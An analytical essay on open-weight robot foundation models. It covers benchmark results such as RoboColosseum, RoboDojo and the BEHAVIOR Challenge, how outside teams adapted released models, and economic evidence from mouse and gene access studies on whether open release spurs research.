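In the Fine-tune Track, each VLA received the same 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks, five per robot. The team recorded the demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot and surroundings as in the tests, and then ran 25 trials of each policy on each task. The table shows the average success rates.

| Model | SO-101 | Franka | YAM pair | G1 humanoid |
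|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| G0.5 (Galaxea) | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 (Robbyant) | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

No policy ever completed a task on the humanoid. The tasks included walking to a table with a box and putting clothes in a washing machine. On average, each policy completed between 13.3% and 23.2% of the steps.

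The models' ranking varies a great deal from robot to robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and got 0.24. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so a model's rank on one robot was almost useless for predicting its rank on another.

Much of this comes from the humanoid, where the ranking rests on small differences in partial progress. Leaving out the humanoid raises W to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings. Each robot also had its own tasks, and the order of the models can reverse from one task to another on the same robot. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never got a marker into a pen holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker away in 88% of trials. Five models and five tasks per robot are too few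 to separate the effect of the robot from that of the tasks.

The Open Track was also a poor guide to results after fine-tuning. Of the five VLAs on the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last without fine-tuning for the task and first with it. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the two tracks used different tasks and starting checkpoints. But a lab choosing a model to fine-tune would do better to fine-tune two or three and compare them than to pick the leader of a zero-shot ranking.

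RoboColosseum has its own conflict of interest, because several of its authors, including Haoquan Fang and Jiafei Duan, also developed MolmoAct2. For the SO-101 and YAM robots, the Open Track VLAs were trained on datasets from the MolmoAct2 project, and the YAM setup also came from that project. MolmoAct2 had the highest estimate of the five VLAs in all six types of task in the Open Track. Blind comparisons can't correct for the advantage a model gets from already suiting the setup. In the Fine-tune Track, where every model started from its base checkpoint and was fine-tuned on the same new data, MolmoAct2 didn't lead on any robot.

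### RoboDojo: the same models on harder tasks

Some 2026 benchmarks have returned to fixed tasks but made them harder. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks after training them on 100 demonstrations for most tasks. The best policy, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had an average success rate of 8.8%, compared with 76% for experts controlling the simulated robot.

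The policies did much worse when their surroundings changed. For 12 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues ran half the trials in the usual scene and half with new backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score, which includes partial progress, fell from 22.0 to 1.6 out of 100, and π0.5's fell from 20.9 to 5.8. Spatial Forcing, a policy that adds better three-dimensional perception to π0.5, held up best but still lost two-thirds of its score.

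Many policies also failed to detect when something had gone wrong. In one task, the robot had to pass a key from one hand to the other and insert it in a lock. Many policies carried on with the insertion even after fumbling the key.

Chen and colleagues also tested ten of the policies on real robots, with 18 tasks on three kinds of two-armed robot. π0.5 did best, with a success rate of 12.8%, while people controlling the same robots by hand succeeded every time. One policy, DM0, failed all 180 of its trials. It often moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely or step in, whereas in a simulator such movement would only have lowered its score.

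A robot model's success rate means very little without the list of tasks. π0.5 succeeded 12.8% of the time in RoboDojo and 84% or 94% of the time in RoboColosseum, though both projects gave it 100 demonstrations per task. RoboColosseum tested it on putting a mug on a coaster or a towel in a basket, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. RoboDojo tested it on plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and taking apart Lego, and trained one copy per robot for all six of that robot's tasks.

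RoboDojo also suggests that finding brittleness doesn't always take a large network of labs. Its rig fixes the positions of the robot, cameras and lights, and all 180 trials of π0.5 took about 3.4 hours. When the team repeated the whole test three times with three of the policies, the overall success rates varied little.

Simulation could make testing even cheaper, if it ranks policies in the same order as real-world tests. In RoboDojo, the simulated and real rankings agreed only partly, though the tasks weren't the same. NVIDIA reports a strong correlation between the rankings in its own RoboLab benchmark and those in RoboArena, and concludes that policies rank in RoboLab as they do in the real world.

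### How much of this needed the weights?

Most of the testing didn't require released weights. RoboArena's remote servers let companies enter proprietary models without handing over their weights, and RoboDojo lets developers test a policy privately in the same way. The top-ranked systems in RoboColosseum's Open Track were Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the testers could reach only through the developers' own services. That access was enough to show that these agents could compete with specialized robot models.

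The weights mattered more when testers wanted to change a model. For the Fine-tune Track, Nguyen and colleagues trained every VLA themselves, using each developer's code. They first trained only the part of GR00T N1.7 that produces movements, and the resulting policy gave the same output regardless of its visual input. For most of the robots, they then trained the whole network instead. With a hosted service, they could have done this only if the developer offered the option.

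Published weights also make results easier to check. When a policy runs on its owner's server, an evaluator can't confirm which model is controlling the robot or whether it has changed since the last test. RoboDojo therefore lists a result as verified only if the developer releases the tested checkpoint, the code and instructions for reproducing the result. It also tests each entry on hidden arrangements of objects to catch policies tuned to the public ones.

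Which robot models get tested has also depended largely on whether their weights are open. All seven policies in RoboArena were public, and so were the base checkpoints of all five VLAs in RoboColosseum. Nguyen and colleagues mention impressive demonstrations from Dyna Robotics, Sunday Robotics, Skild AI and Generalist AI at the start of their paper, but report no results for those companies' models. They could test the general-purpose agents, whose weights are secret, because the developers sell access to them. A robotics company could get its models tested in the same way by opening a hosted service to everyone, as long as its terms let customers publish their findings.

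## What have outside groups built, and why do downloaded models often need more work?

Outside groups have also changed how released models learn, replaced parts of their networks and moved them to different robots. Some of the best-documented examples come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition that a Stanford laboratory ran in 2025 and 2026. Entrants train a simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base to do household chores, such as turning on a radio or cooking a hot dog, and get 200 human demonstrations of each. The organizers rank entries by Q-score, which BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot completes.

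### Rebuilding π0.5

The 2025 challenge had 50 chores, averaging 6.6 minutes each. *Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents*, a page for entrants, offered ready-made training programs for two released robot models, π0 and OpenVLA, along with several older methods.

Three independent researchers won. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, describe how they started from the weights of π0.5 and spent about $13,000, of which a cloud company paid $10,000. (First prize was $1,000.)

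They first replaced the written instructions with a list of 2,048 learned numbers for each chore. The model didn't need to read instructions because the same 50 chores appeared in training and in the test.

They also changed the random noise that π0.5 turns into movements. Normally each number in the noise is independent of the others, whereas in a movement each joint changes position gradually and several joints move together. The team measured how joint positions were correlated in the demonstrations, as a matrix Σ, and drew the noise from N(0, 0.5Σ + 0.5I), where the identity matrix I adds independent noise. The resulting noise somewhat resembles a movement, which makes the first corrections easier to learn.

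Another change dealt with memory. A robot that has just picked up a radio sees almost the same image as one that is about to put it back. The team divided each chore into 5 to 15 stages and trained the model to predict the current one. The software moved to the next stage when at least two of the last three predictions were for that stage.

One of the team's most effective changes was a simple rule that opened the gripper whenever it was closed at a stage where no demonstration had closed it. The demonstrations contained almost no recoveries from mistakes, because the simulator went back to the start of a step whenever a human operator failed at it. As a result, a robot that closed its gripper on empty air usually got stuck. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected chores. It didn't require access to the weights, so a customer of a hosted service could add a similar rule on the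 robot's own computer.

The winning entry had a Q-score of 0.260 and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts. NVIDIA Research's Comet team, which also started from π0.5, came second with 0.251, and third place scored 0.159. *Openpi Comet* (2025), the second-place team's paper, reports a validation score of 0.345. The winners write that they put winning ahead of controlled comparisons, so nobody can tell how much each of their changes to the network contributed.

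### The next year's entries

The 2026 challenge had 100 chores and a shorter time limit. The winning team scored 0.683. The table compares some of the other entries.

| Team | Year | Starting model | Q-score | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025 | π0.5 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| Comet | 2025 | π0.5 | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| IF1001 | 2026 | Cosmos 3 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Robot Learning Collective | 2026 | π0.5, with GPT-6 Astra on some chores | 0.446 | 27.3% |

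The IF1001 team (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*) came second. They started from a 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's world action model, but took much from the 2025 winners, including the division into stages, the method of feeding the stage to the network and the gripper rules. They also trained on successful runs from Comet's robot.

So methods that one team developed on Physical Intelligence's model helped another team with NVIDIA's model within a year. The second team used the first team's published methods and data, not the weights of π0.5, but those weights had let the first team, which had three people, develop the methods on a small budget. Training IF1001 took more compute, at over 13,500 GPU-hours.

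The 2025 winners came back with a larger team and finished ninth. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report that their π0.5-based policy improved from 0.260 to 0.371 on the chores common to both years. They attribute the gain to longer training, more chores, changes to the model and bug fixes, but can't separate the effects of each.

To understand the network's failures, the team also mapped which parts of each camera image most influenced the robot's movements. The maps highlighted the same few spots in every frame, whatever the robot was looking at, because a few positions in the pretrained image encoder carried abnormally large numbers. The 12 worst spots took up 32% of the network's attention to the images. The team moved this excess attention to extra placeholder inputs, and the highlighted areas then followed the objects and grippers. They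 have no evidence that this made the robot succeed more often, but nobody could have made the diagnosis through a service that returns only movements.

The weights were less useful on the hardest chores. On 14 of them, the team let GPT-6 Astra control the robot, without having access to Astra's weights. After practising in the simulator and writing notes for itself, Astra scored 0.639 on average, compared with 0.108 for the π0.5-based policy. The comparison is biased in Astra's favour, because the team chose these chores partly because Astra had done better on them. Astra also cost tens of dollars per attempt and took about 17 times as long as the simulated events.

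### Community recordings and public datasets

Two other projects show what outsiders can do with shared data. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, led development of SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) trained it on 481 datasets that individual users had uploaded. These contained 22,900 recordings, or about 100 hours if the cameras ran at 30 frames a second. The developers released the model, code and training data, so SmolVLA comes close to open source in the strict sense.

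The recordings needed a lot of cleaning up. Some had instructions as short as "Hold" or "Up", and others had none, so the team used a vision-language model to write new ones. The name "laptop" might refer to an overhead camera in one dataset and a side camera in another. Shukor and colleagues found that these inconsistent names harmed training, so they relabelled the cameras by hand.

They then fine-tuned two versions of the model for three tasks on a low-cost arm, the SO-100. The version without the community data averaged 51.7%, and the version with it averaged 78.3%. π0, fine-tuned for the same tasks, averaged 61.7%. The developers call these scores success rates, but they include partial credit. With the community data, the score for stacking rose from 40% to 90% and the score for sorting from 35% to 70%, but the score for simple pick-and-place fell slightly, from 80% to 75%.

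Alibaba's Qwen team worked on a much larger scale. Its *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLA trained on about 38,100 hours of data, all from open robot datasets and videos of people using their hands. The total needs some unpacking:

| Source | Hours |
|---|---|
| Open robot datasets, real and simulated | 11,420 |
| Videos of people | 1,933 |
| The same human activity, redrawn with robot arms | 24,808 |

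To make the redrawn videos, the team's software tracks the person's hands and places an imaginary gripper between the thumb and the first two fingers. It erases the person's arms, finds a spot from which a robot arm could reach the gripper's whole path, and draws the arm in. The team did this for 15 types of two-armed robot. The 24,808 hours therefore repeat the same activities with different robot bodies. More than 3,600 hours of the robot data came from simulation, which leaves at most about 7,800 hours from real robots, less than the 10,000 hours used to train π0.

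Adding data from more robots can make a model worse. Suppose two robots face each other across a table and both move a cup towards the window. If each measures movement from its own base, one might record +5 cm and the other −5 cm. A network that can't tell the robots apart could learn to output the average, which is zero. The Qwen team measures gripper movements from the camera's point of view instead, so movements that look alike have similar numbers. It reports that the resulting model beats π0.5 in a range of unfamiliar conditions and ranks first among general-purpose models on a public real-robot benchmark.

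However, *Qwen-VLA* (2026), from a month earlier, describes a Qwen model trained on over 1,000 hours of in-house robot recordings as well as open data.

### Praxis-1 on other robots

Runway's Praxis-1 offers a more direct test of moving one model between robot bodies. Before releasing the weights in November 2026, Runway gave early access to three robot makers. Noble Machines ran the model on a legged humanoid, Standard Bots on a six-jointed industrial arm and Ultra on a two-armed warehouse robot. Runway says a single checkpoint adapted to these robots with light fine-tuning. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) includes videos of the partners' robots, two of them played at double speed, but gives no success rates.

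It does give a figure for the robot that Google used for RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2. Praxis-1's original training data didn't include this robot, but after fine-tuning on it, the model succeeded 80.0% of the time in SimplerEnv, a simulator, compared with 52.4% for Google's original RT-1 policy. That is good evidence that the model can learn to control an unfamiliar robot. But the RT-1 policy is nearly four years older, and the simulator doesn't reproduce hardware problems such as loose cameras and worn grippers. The partners also did their work before the public release, so their results can't show how well a company would do with only the downloaded model.

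### Counting the papers

Research on VLAs has grown quickly. Reuss's *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026* (2025) surveyed submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Its keyword counts, as reported in Axiom's *The VLA Explosion* (2026), rose from 1 submission in 2024 to 6 in 2025 and 164 in 2026. HumanSignal found 1,228 VLA papers in the robotics section of a public archive between February 2023 and June 2026, and the yearly volume rose fivefold.

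These numbers suggest that many groups can now do this kind of work, but they don't separate groups that used released weights from those that trained their own models. Some of the growth may also come from researchers adopting a fashionable term for work they would have done anyway. A large number of papers doesn't guarantee progress either. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, concludes that labs' tests and measures differ so much that it is hard to tell real improvements from favourable choices of test. A more useful count would record which checkpoint each paper started from and whether its result held on a real robot elsewhere.

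### The objection that robotics won't have a "Llama moment"

The first version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, gave many software teams a base they could adapt, shrink and run with tools they already had. Jayaraj (2026), who runs hardware engineering and manufacturing at the agricultural robot company Four Growers, argues in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* that downloadable robot models won't have the same effect. A robot policy has to work through a particular machine in a particular place, and both keep changing.

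One account describes a small four-legged robot that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its feet and lost contact with the ground when given the mirror-image command. The legs carried the robot's weight differently in each direction.

Following one command helps show where such problems come from. For example, an arm might be told to take a plastic part out of a *fixture*, a frame that holds each part in the same place.

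1. The policy receives the camera images and outputs a chunk of target joint positions. At 50 commands a second, the targets are 20 milliseconds apart.
2. The robot's controller, which is separate from the policy, works out a path between the targets and checks it against the limits on speed, joint angles and safety.
3. A *servo loop* measures where each joint actually is, compares that with where it should be, and adjusts the motor. On a typical industrial robot it does this about 1,000 times a second, or about 20 times per target.
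4. The gripper touches the part, and how the part responds depends on friction, stiffness and the exact point of contact.

The servo loop corrects errors in following the policy's targets, but it can't correct a wrong target. If someone bumps a camera and turns it by one degree, an object 60 cm away appears to shift by about 1 cm, and the servo loop will move the gripper to the wrong place. A second camera on the wrist may let the policy correct its aim as the gripper moves, if its training covered such corrections.

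The gripper can cause trouble even when every joint is in the right place. Suppose the fingers close 2 mm too far. If they give way by 1 mm for each newton of force, they squeeze the part with 2 newtons. Fingers ten times as stiff squeeze it with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2 kg bag of flour. A policy that learned with soft fingers could crush the part with a movement that was harmless before. Smoothing jerky commands doesn't always help because, as Jayaraj points out, it can make the tool arrive late.

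Fixtures also move when a customer changes its process, and dirt builds up over weeks. Jayaraj uses the term "site drift" for the growing mismatch between the robot as it was when it passed its acceptance test and as it is now. When a line stops, engineers first compare the last good cycle with the failed one, and often find that the policy is doing exactly what it did before.

The BEHAVIOR entries had similar trouble, even without wear or dirt. Larchenko and colleagues' policy scored 0.757 at cooking bacon in 2025 and zero in 2026. In seven of the ten new test scenes, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in any demonstration. The policy also scored zero in the other three, so the shelf height can't be the whole explanation. What GPT-6 Astra had learned by practising with a lighter robot base and different cameras didn't carry over to the official robot.

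### Would more sites help?

Someone who favours open release could answer that so much variation in cameras, grippers and fixtures is a reason for more people to experiment.

This is a good answer for differences that a model can learn to handle. The 481 community datasets improved SmolVLA even though they came from many people's improvised setups. Variety of tasks seems to help as well. Larchenko and colleagues observed that policies trained on one chore did not try to recover from mistakes, those trained on 50 made tentative attempts, and those trained on 100 made more frequent and confident ones. None of that training included demonstrations of recovery.

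It helps less with drift. If a fixture in one factory has moved 3 mm, no experiment elsewhere will reveal it. Engineers at that factory can still use the weights to run the same model on images from before and after the fault and check whether its output changed. But that benefit comes from controlling the model and doesn't require anyone else to have a copy.

The failure records are a harder problem. A useful record includes what the controller was doing, what physically went wrong and which recovery worked, and it usually belongs to the customer. Jayaraj says contracts prevent companies from pooling this data the way self-driving car fleets do, and that lessons from a fault on one line often don't apply to the next. He cites an investor's estimate that about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data exist worldwide. The real-robot data used to train Qwen-RobotManip is less than 3% of that.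 The Qwen team left out some public recordings, but most robot data is probably private.

How much the field loses this way depends on how useful the records would be to others, and the evidence is mixed. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot that makes pour-over coffee. When it failed at one step of handling the filter, simply trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials. Adding a network that used information about what the robot had just done raised this to 94. At another step, the figure rose from 8 to 82. So information about a failure can be very useful to the robot that failed, but this doesn't show that one factory's records would help another.

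Larchenko and colleagues got less from adding recoveries to their training data. Scripted recoveries raised success with the radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. Human corrections raised the score for setting up a coffee station from 0.267 to 0.367, but that gain could have been due to chance. Longer training closed most of the gap anyway. Models may therefore be able to learn some of what the private records contain in other ways, at least in simulation.

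Jayaraj offers examples from experience rather than measurements, and he accepts that access to models will widen the range of tasks robots attempt. His standard for a real Llama moment is that another team can adapt a model to its own robot, put it to work for a customer without the developer's help, and still explain a failure weeks later. None of the projects above meets that standard. The BEHAVIOR teams worked in simulation, SmolVLA's and Qwen's results come from the models' own developers, and Runway hasn't published its partners' failures.

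His objection therefore seems stronger against claims about working robots than against claims about research, where released weights have clearly been useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics*, argue that future progress will depend less on model architecture than on better systems for producing data and evaluating policies. If they are right, weights are easier to share than the systems that progress will depend on. Someone could test whether pooled experience helps at a new site by training a model on failure records from several factories and trying it in a factory that contributed none.

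## Would the progress have happened without open release?

The small team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge built on π0.5, whose weights Physical Intelligence had published. The team could not have afforded to train such a model itself. Without π0.5, it might have developed much the same methods on another open model, such as OpenVLA, or another team might have developed them a few months later. The effect of the release can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

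Paper counts don't establish whether the progress would have happened without open release. VLA submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference jumped after the release of π0's weights, but over the same period, money and researchers were pouring into robotics, labs were recording more data, and the vision-language models underneath VLAs were improving. Any of these could have raised the count. Demand may also have encouraged open release, since a developer has more reason to release a model when many people already want one.

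The answer also depends on how many developers would have kept their weights private. If only Physical Intelligence had done so, many of its users would have picked another open model, and the field might have lost little. But most small groups would have had no foundation model to adapt if every developer had done the same.

The closest causal evidence comes from biology, where economists have found cases in which access to some research materials changed while access to similar ones stayed the same.

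### Engineered mice

Biologists have engineered thousands of strains of laboratory mice, often to imitate a human disease. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two techniques for doing this. One, Cre-lox, switches a gene on or off in one type of tissue. The other, Onco, inserts a gene that makes the mouse prone to cancer. DuPont's terms for academics included costly licences, yearly progress reports and a claim on later discoveries.

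In 1998 and 1999, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed most of these burdens for academic researchers. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a scientist who wanted one of the mice now had to fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used these agreements as a natural experiment. It counted citations through 2006 to the papers that first described each of 2,171 mice. Scientists who use a mouse usually cite its paper, so citations roughly measure use. The agreements covered 130 of the mice. Nearly all the rest were "knock-out" mice, made by a technique that scientists could already use freely.

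The method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that citations to the DuPont mice rise from 10 a year to 15, while citations to the other mice rise from 10 to 12. Growth in the field would have raised citations to the DuPont mice to 12 anyway, so the agreements account only for the rise from 12 to 15, which is 25%. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influences citations to all the mice equally, such as a larger research budget. It is valid only if citations to the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the agreements.

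The table shows the estimated effects, including who did the new work and what it was about.

| Type of citation | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| Senior author had never cited the mouse before | +38% |
| Senior author had cited it before | +13% (could be chance) |
| Keywords never before linked to the mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already linked to it | −8% (could be chance) |

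Most of the extra work came from newcomers, and much of it went in new directions. This is close to what advocates of open robot models hope for. Researchers with an established programme will often pay for a licence, but those with a speculative idea from another field may not bother.

Ending the restrictions also affected the two techniques differently. Before the agreements, most academics could hardly get Cre-lox mice. They could get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, but risked trouble with DuPont if their work moved towards an application. After the restrictions ended, citations to Cre-lox mice rose by 120% in basic-research journals, with no change in applied journals. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57% in applied journals, with no significant change in basic ones. Access to the mice seems to have mattered most for exploratory work, and freedom from the owner's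 later claims for applied work.

These splits rest on very few mice, since only 28 of the 130 were Cre-lox. The overall result is more reliable, but its size depends on the method. In the lecture slides *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) reports a check that allowed for the DuPont mice having been on a different trend all along. The check found no sign of such a trend. The estimated effect started at about 15%, which is only weakly distinguishable from chance, and grew by about 5% a year.

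Easier access could also have discouraged people from making new mice. The final version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) finds no fall in the number of new engineered mice. That is reassuring about academic scientists, who get much of their reward from citations, but it may not apply to a company that has to earn back the cost of training a robot model.

### Celera's genes

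The second case involves data, so it is a little closer to model weights. In the late 1990s two groups were racing to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, published a draft in 2001 and kept control of the genes the public project had not yet sequenced.

Celera's terms were fairly generous to academics. Anyone could look at the data, and university scientists could use it for free in non-commercial research and publish the results. They could not redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003.

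*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010, revised 2013) compares the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the others. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Part of that gap arose because the public project had targeted some medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising genes on average, and not because of Celera's terms. After adjusting for how much scientists had published on each gene before anyone sequenced it, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

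She also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene didn't predict which group it fell into, so the extra year of restrictions was close to random. Scientists soon published on both groups at similar rates, but when the data ended in 2009, the genes that became public in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a disease or other trait. The results are consistent with one extra year of restrictions permanently setting research back by a year.

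Williams notes that this doesn't make Celera's entry a bad thing. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared. If competition from Celera sped up sequencing of the whole genome, the gain could have outweighed the loss on 1,682 genes. She takes the existence of Celera's data as given and estimates only how the restrictions affected its use.

### Resource centres

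Biological resource centres collect materials such as cell lines, check them and send them to other laboratories. *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2006; final version 2011) examines what happened to research on a material after it entered one of these centres. Materials often arrived for reasons unrelated to their scientific qualities, so their arrival was close to an experiment.

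The same kind of before-and-after comparison as in the mouse study showed that materials in the centres differed from other materials to begin with, and that entering a centre also increased the later research that built on them. This increase grew over time and varied with the conditions of the deposit.

Besides removing a legal barrier, a centre confirms that a cell line is correctly labelled and keeps it available after the original lab has lost interest. The nearest equivalent for a robot model would be somebody who keeps the checkpoints, code and documentation working together. Weights that nobody maintains may have a much smaller effect.

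### Why did gene patents make so little difference?

A later study of genes, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), points the other way. It compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. It also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, which makes approval partly a matter of luck. Both comparisons suggest that, on average, gene patents had little effect on later research or product development.

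Williams worked on both gene studies, so their different findings do not reflect a dispute between opposing groups of researchers. The findings most likely differ because the restrictions did. A patent application discloses the gene's sequence, and a scientist can often begin work without asking the owner for anything. Celera required users to accept a contract before they saw the data, and DuPont's terms could prevent scientists from obtaining the animal itself.

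The mouse study supports this explanation. The University of Utah held a patent on the knock-out technique but didn't enforce it, and scientists used knock-out mice freely, so an unenforced patent may be no obstacle. The Onco mice show that an owner's rights can still matter when scientists already have the material, if they expect the owner to enforce those rights.

Another possible reason is that a patent encourages its owner to develop a gene while discouraging everyone else, and the two effects roughly cancel out. An average near zero could also hide a few patents that did real damage. None of the studies tests these explanations against each other.

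For robot models, the distinction between owning something and withholding it matters. If a developer publishes a paper but keeps the weights, nobody can run the model from the paper, so the situation is closer to Cre-lox before 1998 than to a gene patent. Downloadable weights with a ban on commercial use are more like the Onco mice. A hosted service somewhat resembles Celera's database, which people could use immediately but only on the owner's terms. The Celera results suggest that even fairly light terms can discourage people.

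### How well does the comparison carry over?

There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of open-weight AI models, for robots or language. Download counts and lists of derived models show that people use the weights, but not how much research those people would have done with a hosted service or a different model.

The biological studies therefore have to stand in for evidence about robots, and there are several reasons to expect different results.

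Mice and genes stay useful for a long time. The effect of the mouse agreements built up slowly. After an adjustment period of about two years, citations were 22% higher for the next three years and 43% higher after that. Physical Intelligence announced π0.7 within 14 months of releasing π0's weights, so a robot model may be out of date before it could bring most of the benefit seen with mice. But robotics researchers publish faster than biologists, and some of what they learn outlasts the model, as the BEHAVIOR winners' methods did.

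Hardware is another difference. Mouse geneticists already had laboratories and animal facilities, so DuPont's terms were often their main obstacle. Someone new to robotics who gets free model weights still has to buy an arm and a graphics card and spend many hours recording demonstrations. Free weights do little for people who would be stopped by any of these other requirements. Simulation weakens this objection for some kinds of research, but not for tests of whether a robot works in a real kitchen.

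Robot models also have closer substitutes than genes do. A lab that wants to teach an arm to fold towels can choose from several open models, whereas a scientist studying one gene can't switch to another because it is free. Any single release therefore matters less, but we can infer much less from this about what would happen if all the open models disappeared.

Robot models have some advantages over mice. The Jackson Laboratory has to breed and ship each mouse, but the thousandth download of a model's weights costs almost nothing. People can also alter the weights in many ways and pass on the altered version, if the licence allows it.

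The biological evidence makes it likely that publishing weights leads to more research, and more varied research, than keeping them private, but it is too weak to estimate the size of the effect. A figure such as 30% describes academic papers about mice in one period and could be much too high or too low for robots. Papers are also an imperfect measure of progress. Williams's count of diagnostic tests is closer to a measure of what people can use, and the equivalent in robotics would be a count of robots that do a job reliably.

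### A study that could settle more

Researchers could apply the same method to robot models by comparing one developer's released and unreleased models. This would control for many of the other things that attract attention, such as the developer's reputation and the quality of its demonstrations.

Suppose a company describes two models, A and B, in papers published on the same day. Six months later it releases the weights of A and keeps B private. The table gives invented counts of outside papers that build on each model.

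| Model | Six months before the release | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| A (released) | 10 | 40 |
| B (not released) | 8 | 20 |

Work on A has grown from 10 papers to 40, while work on B, which had no release, has grown from 8 to 20. Someone who looked only at A would attribute all 30 additional papers to the release. A simple difference-in-differences estimate subtracts B's growth of 12 papers, which leaves 18. If we instead assume that A would have grown by the same factor as B, 2.5, it would have reached 25 papers without the release, which leaves 15.

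Even an estimate of 18 added papers may be far too high. Suppose that six of the groups that wrote papers on A would have worked on B if A's weights had stayed private. B would then have had 26 papers, a rise of 18. If A had also risen by 18, it would have had 28. There would have been 54 papers on the two models without the release, compared with 60 with it. In that case, the release added only six papers to the field and moved another six from B to A. Researchers would therefore need to count work across the whole field as well as work on each model.

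They would also have to decide what counts as building on a model. If the count includes only papers that ran the weights, B will score zero by definition. A fairer count would include papers that reimplement B's method, test its central idea or use it through a hosted service. Ideally, the people counting would not know which models the developer had released.

With counts this small, chance alone could also easily move the estimate of 18 by about 9 in either direction. The mouse study covered 130 affected mice and Williams's study covered 1,682 genes, while no robotics company has released more than a handful of models. A useful study would have to pool models from many developers and compare each released model with an unreleased one of similar age and quality.

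The hardest problem is that developers choose which models to release. If a company releases its older models and keeps the best private, the private ones may attract more interest simply because they are better. If it releases the models outsiders have been asking for, the bias favors the released ones. Comparing models released after different delays could reduce this bias, as comparing the two groups of Celera genes did, but only if the length of the delay had little to do with how promising the model was.

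A developer could avoid much of this with a lottery. If 150 labs applied for early access to a new model, it could give 50 of them the weights, give 50 access to a hosted service, and ask 50 to wait six months. Comparing what the three groups produced would show how much access helps, and how much of that help depends on having the weights. The lottery would still miss people who would download a free model on a whim but never apply for one. In the mouse study, newcomers accounted for most of the increase.

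## What does a developer give up by releasing its weights?

Most of the benefits of an open release go to people other than the developer. The developer pays for the recordings and the training, but anyone can use the result, including its competitors. If companies turn out to lose more than they gain from this, they will stop releasing their models, and the labs that depend on those models will lose out too.

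### What competitors and customers get

A competitor that downloads released weights saves the most on data. Brett Adcock, the founder of the humanoid-robot company Figure, expected to spend at least $100 million on data in 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). A company that downloads π0.5 needs only enough recordings to fine-tune it.

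The competitor doesn't get the recordings, so it can't use them to train a different kind of network. But it can record a robot running the released model and train on those recordings instead. The IF1001 team did something close to this in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, when it trained NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 partly on successful runs by Comet's policy, which was based on Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Some of what π0.5 had learned probably passed into Cosmos 3 that way.

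Physical Intelligence has also gained from other companies' releases. This Week in Robotic Learning's *What Is Generalist Up To?* points out that its models start from Google's open-weight PaliGemma family. Google has a robot model of its own, Gemini Robotics, so its release saved a future competitor the cost of training a vision-language model. (Google's parent company, Alphabet, has since invested in that competitor through its growth fund, CapitalG.)

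A developer can also lose paying customers. A robot maker that runs a model on its own computers has little reason to buy access from the developer, except for convenience, and other companies can sell that too. For example, Runway released Praxis-1 under a licence that allows commercial use, and a company called Reactor offers hosted access to it.

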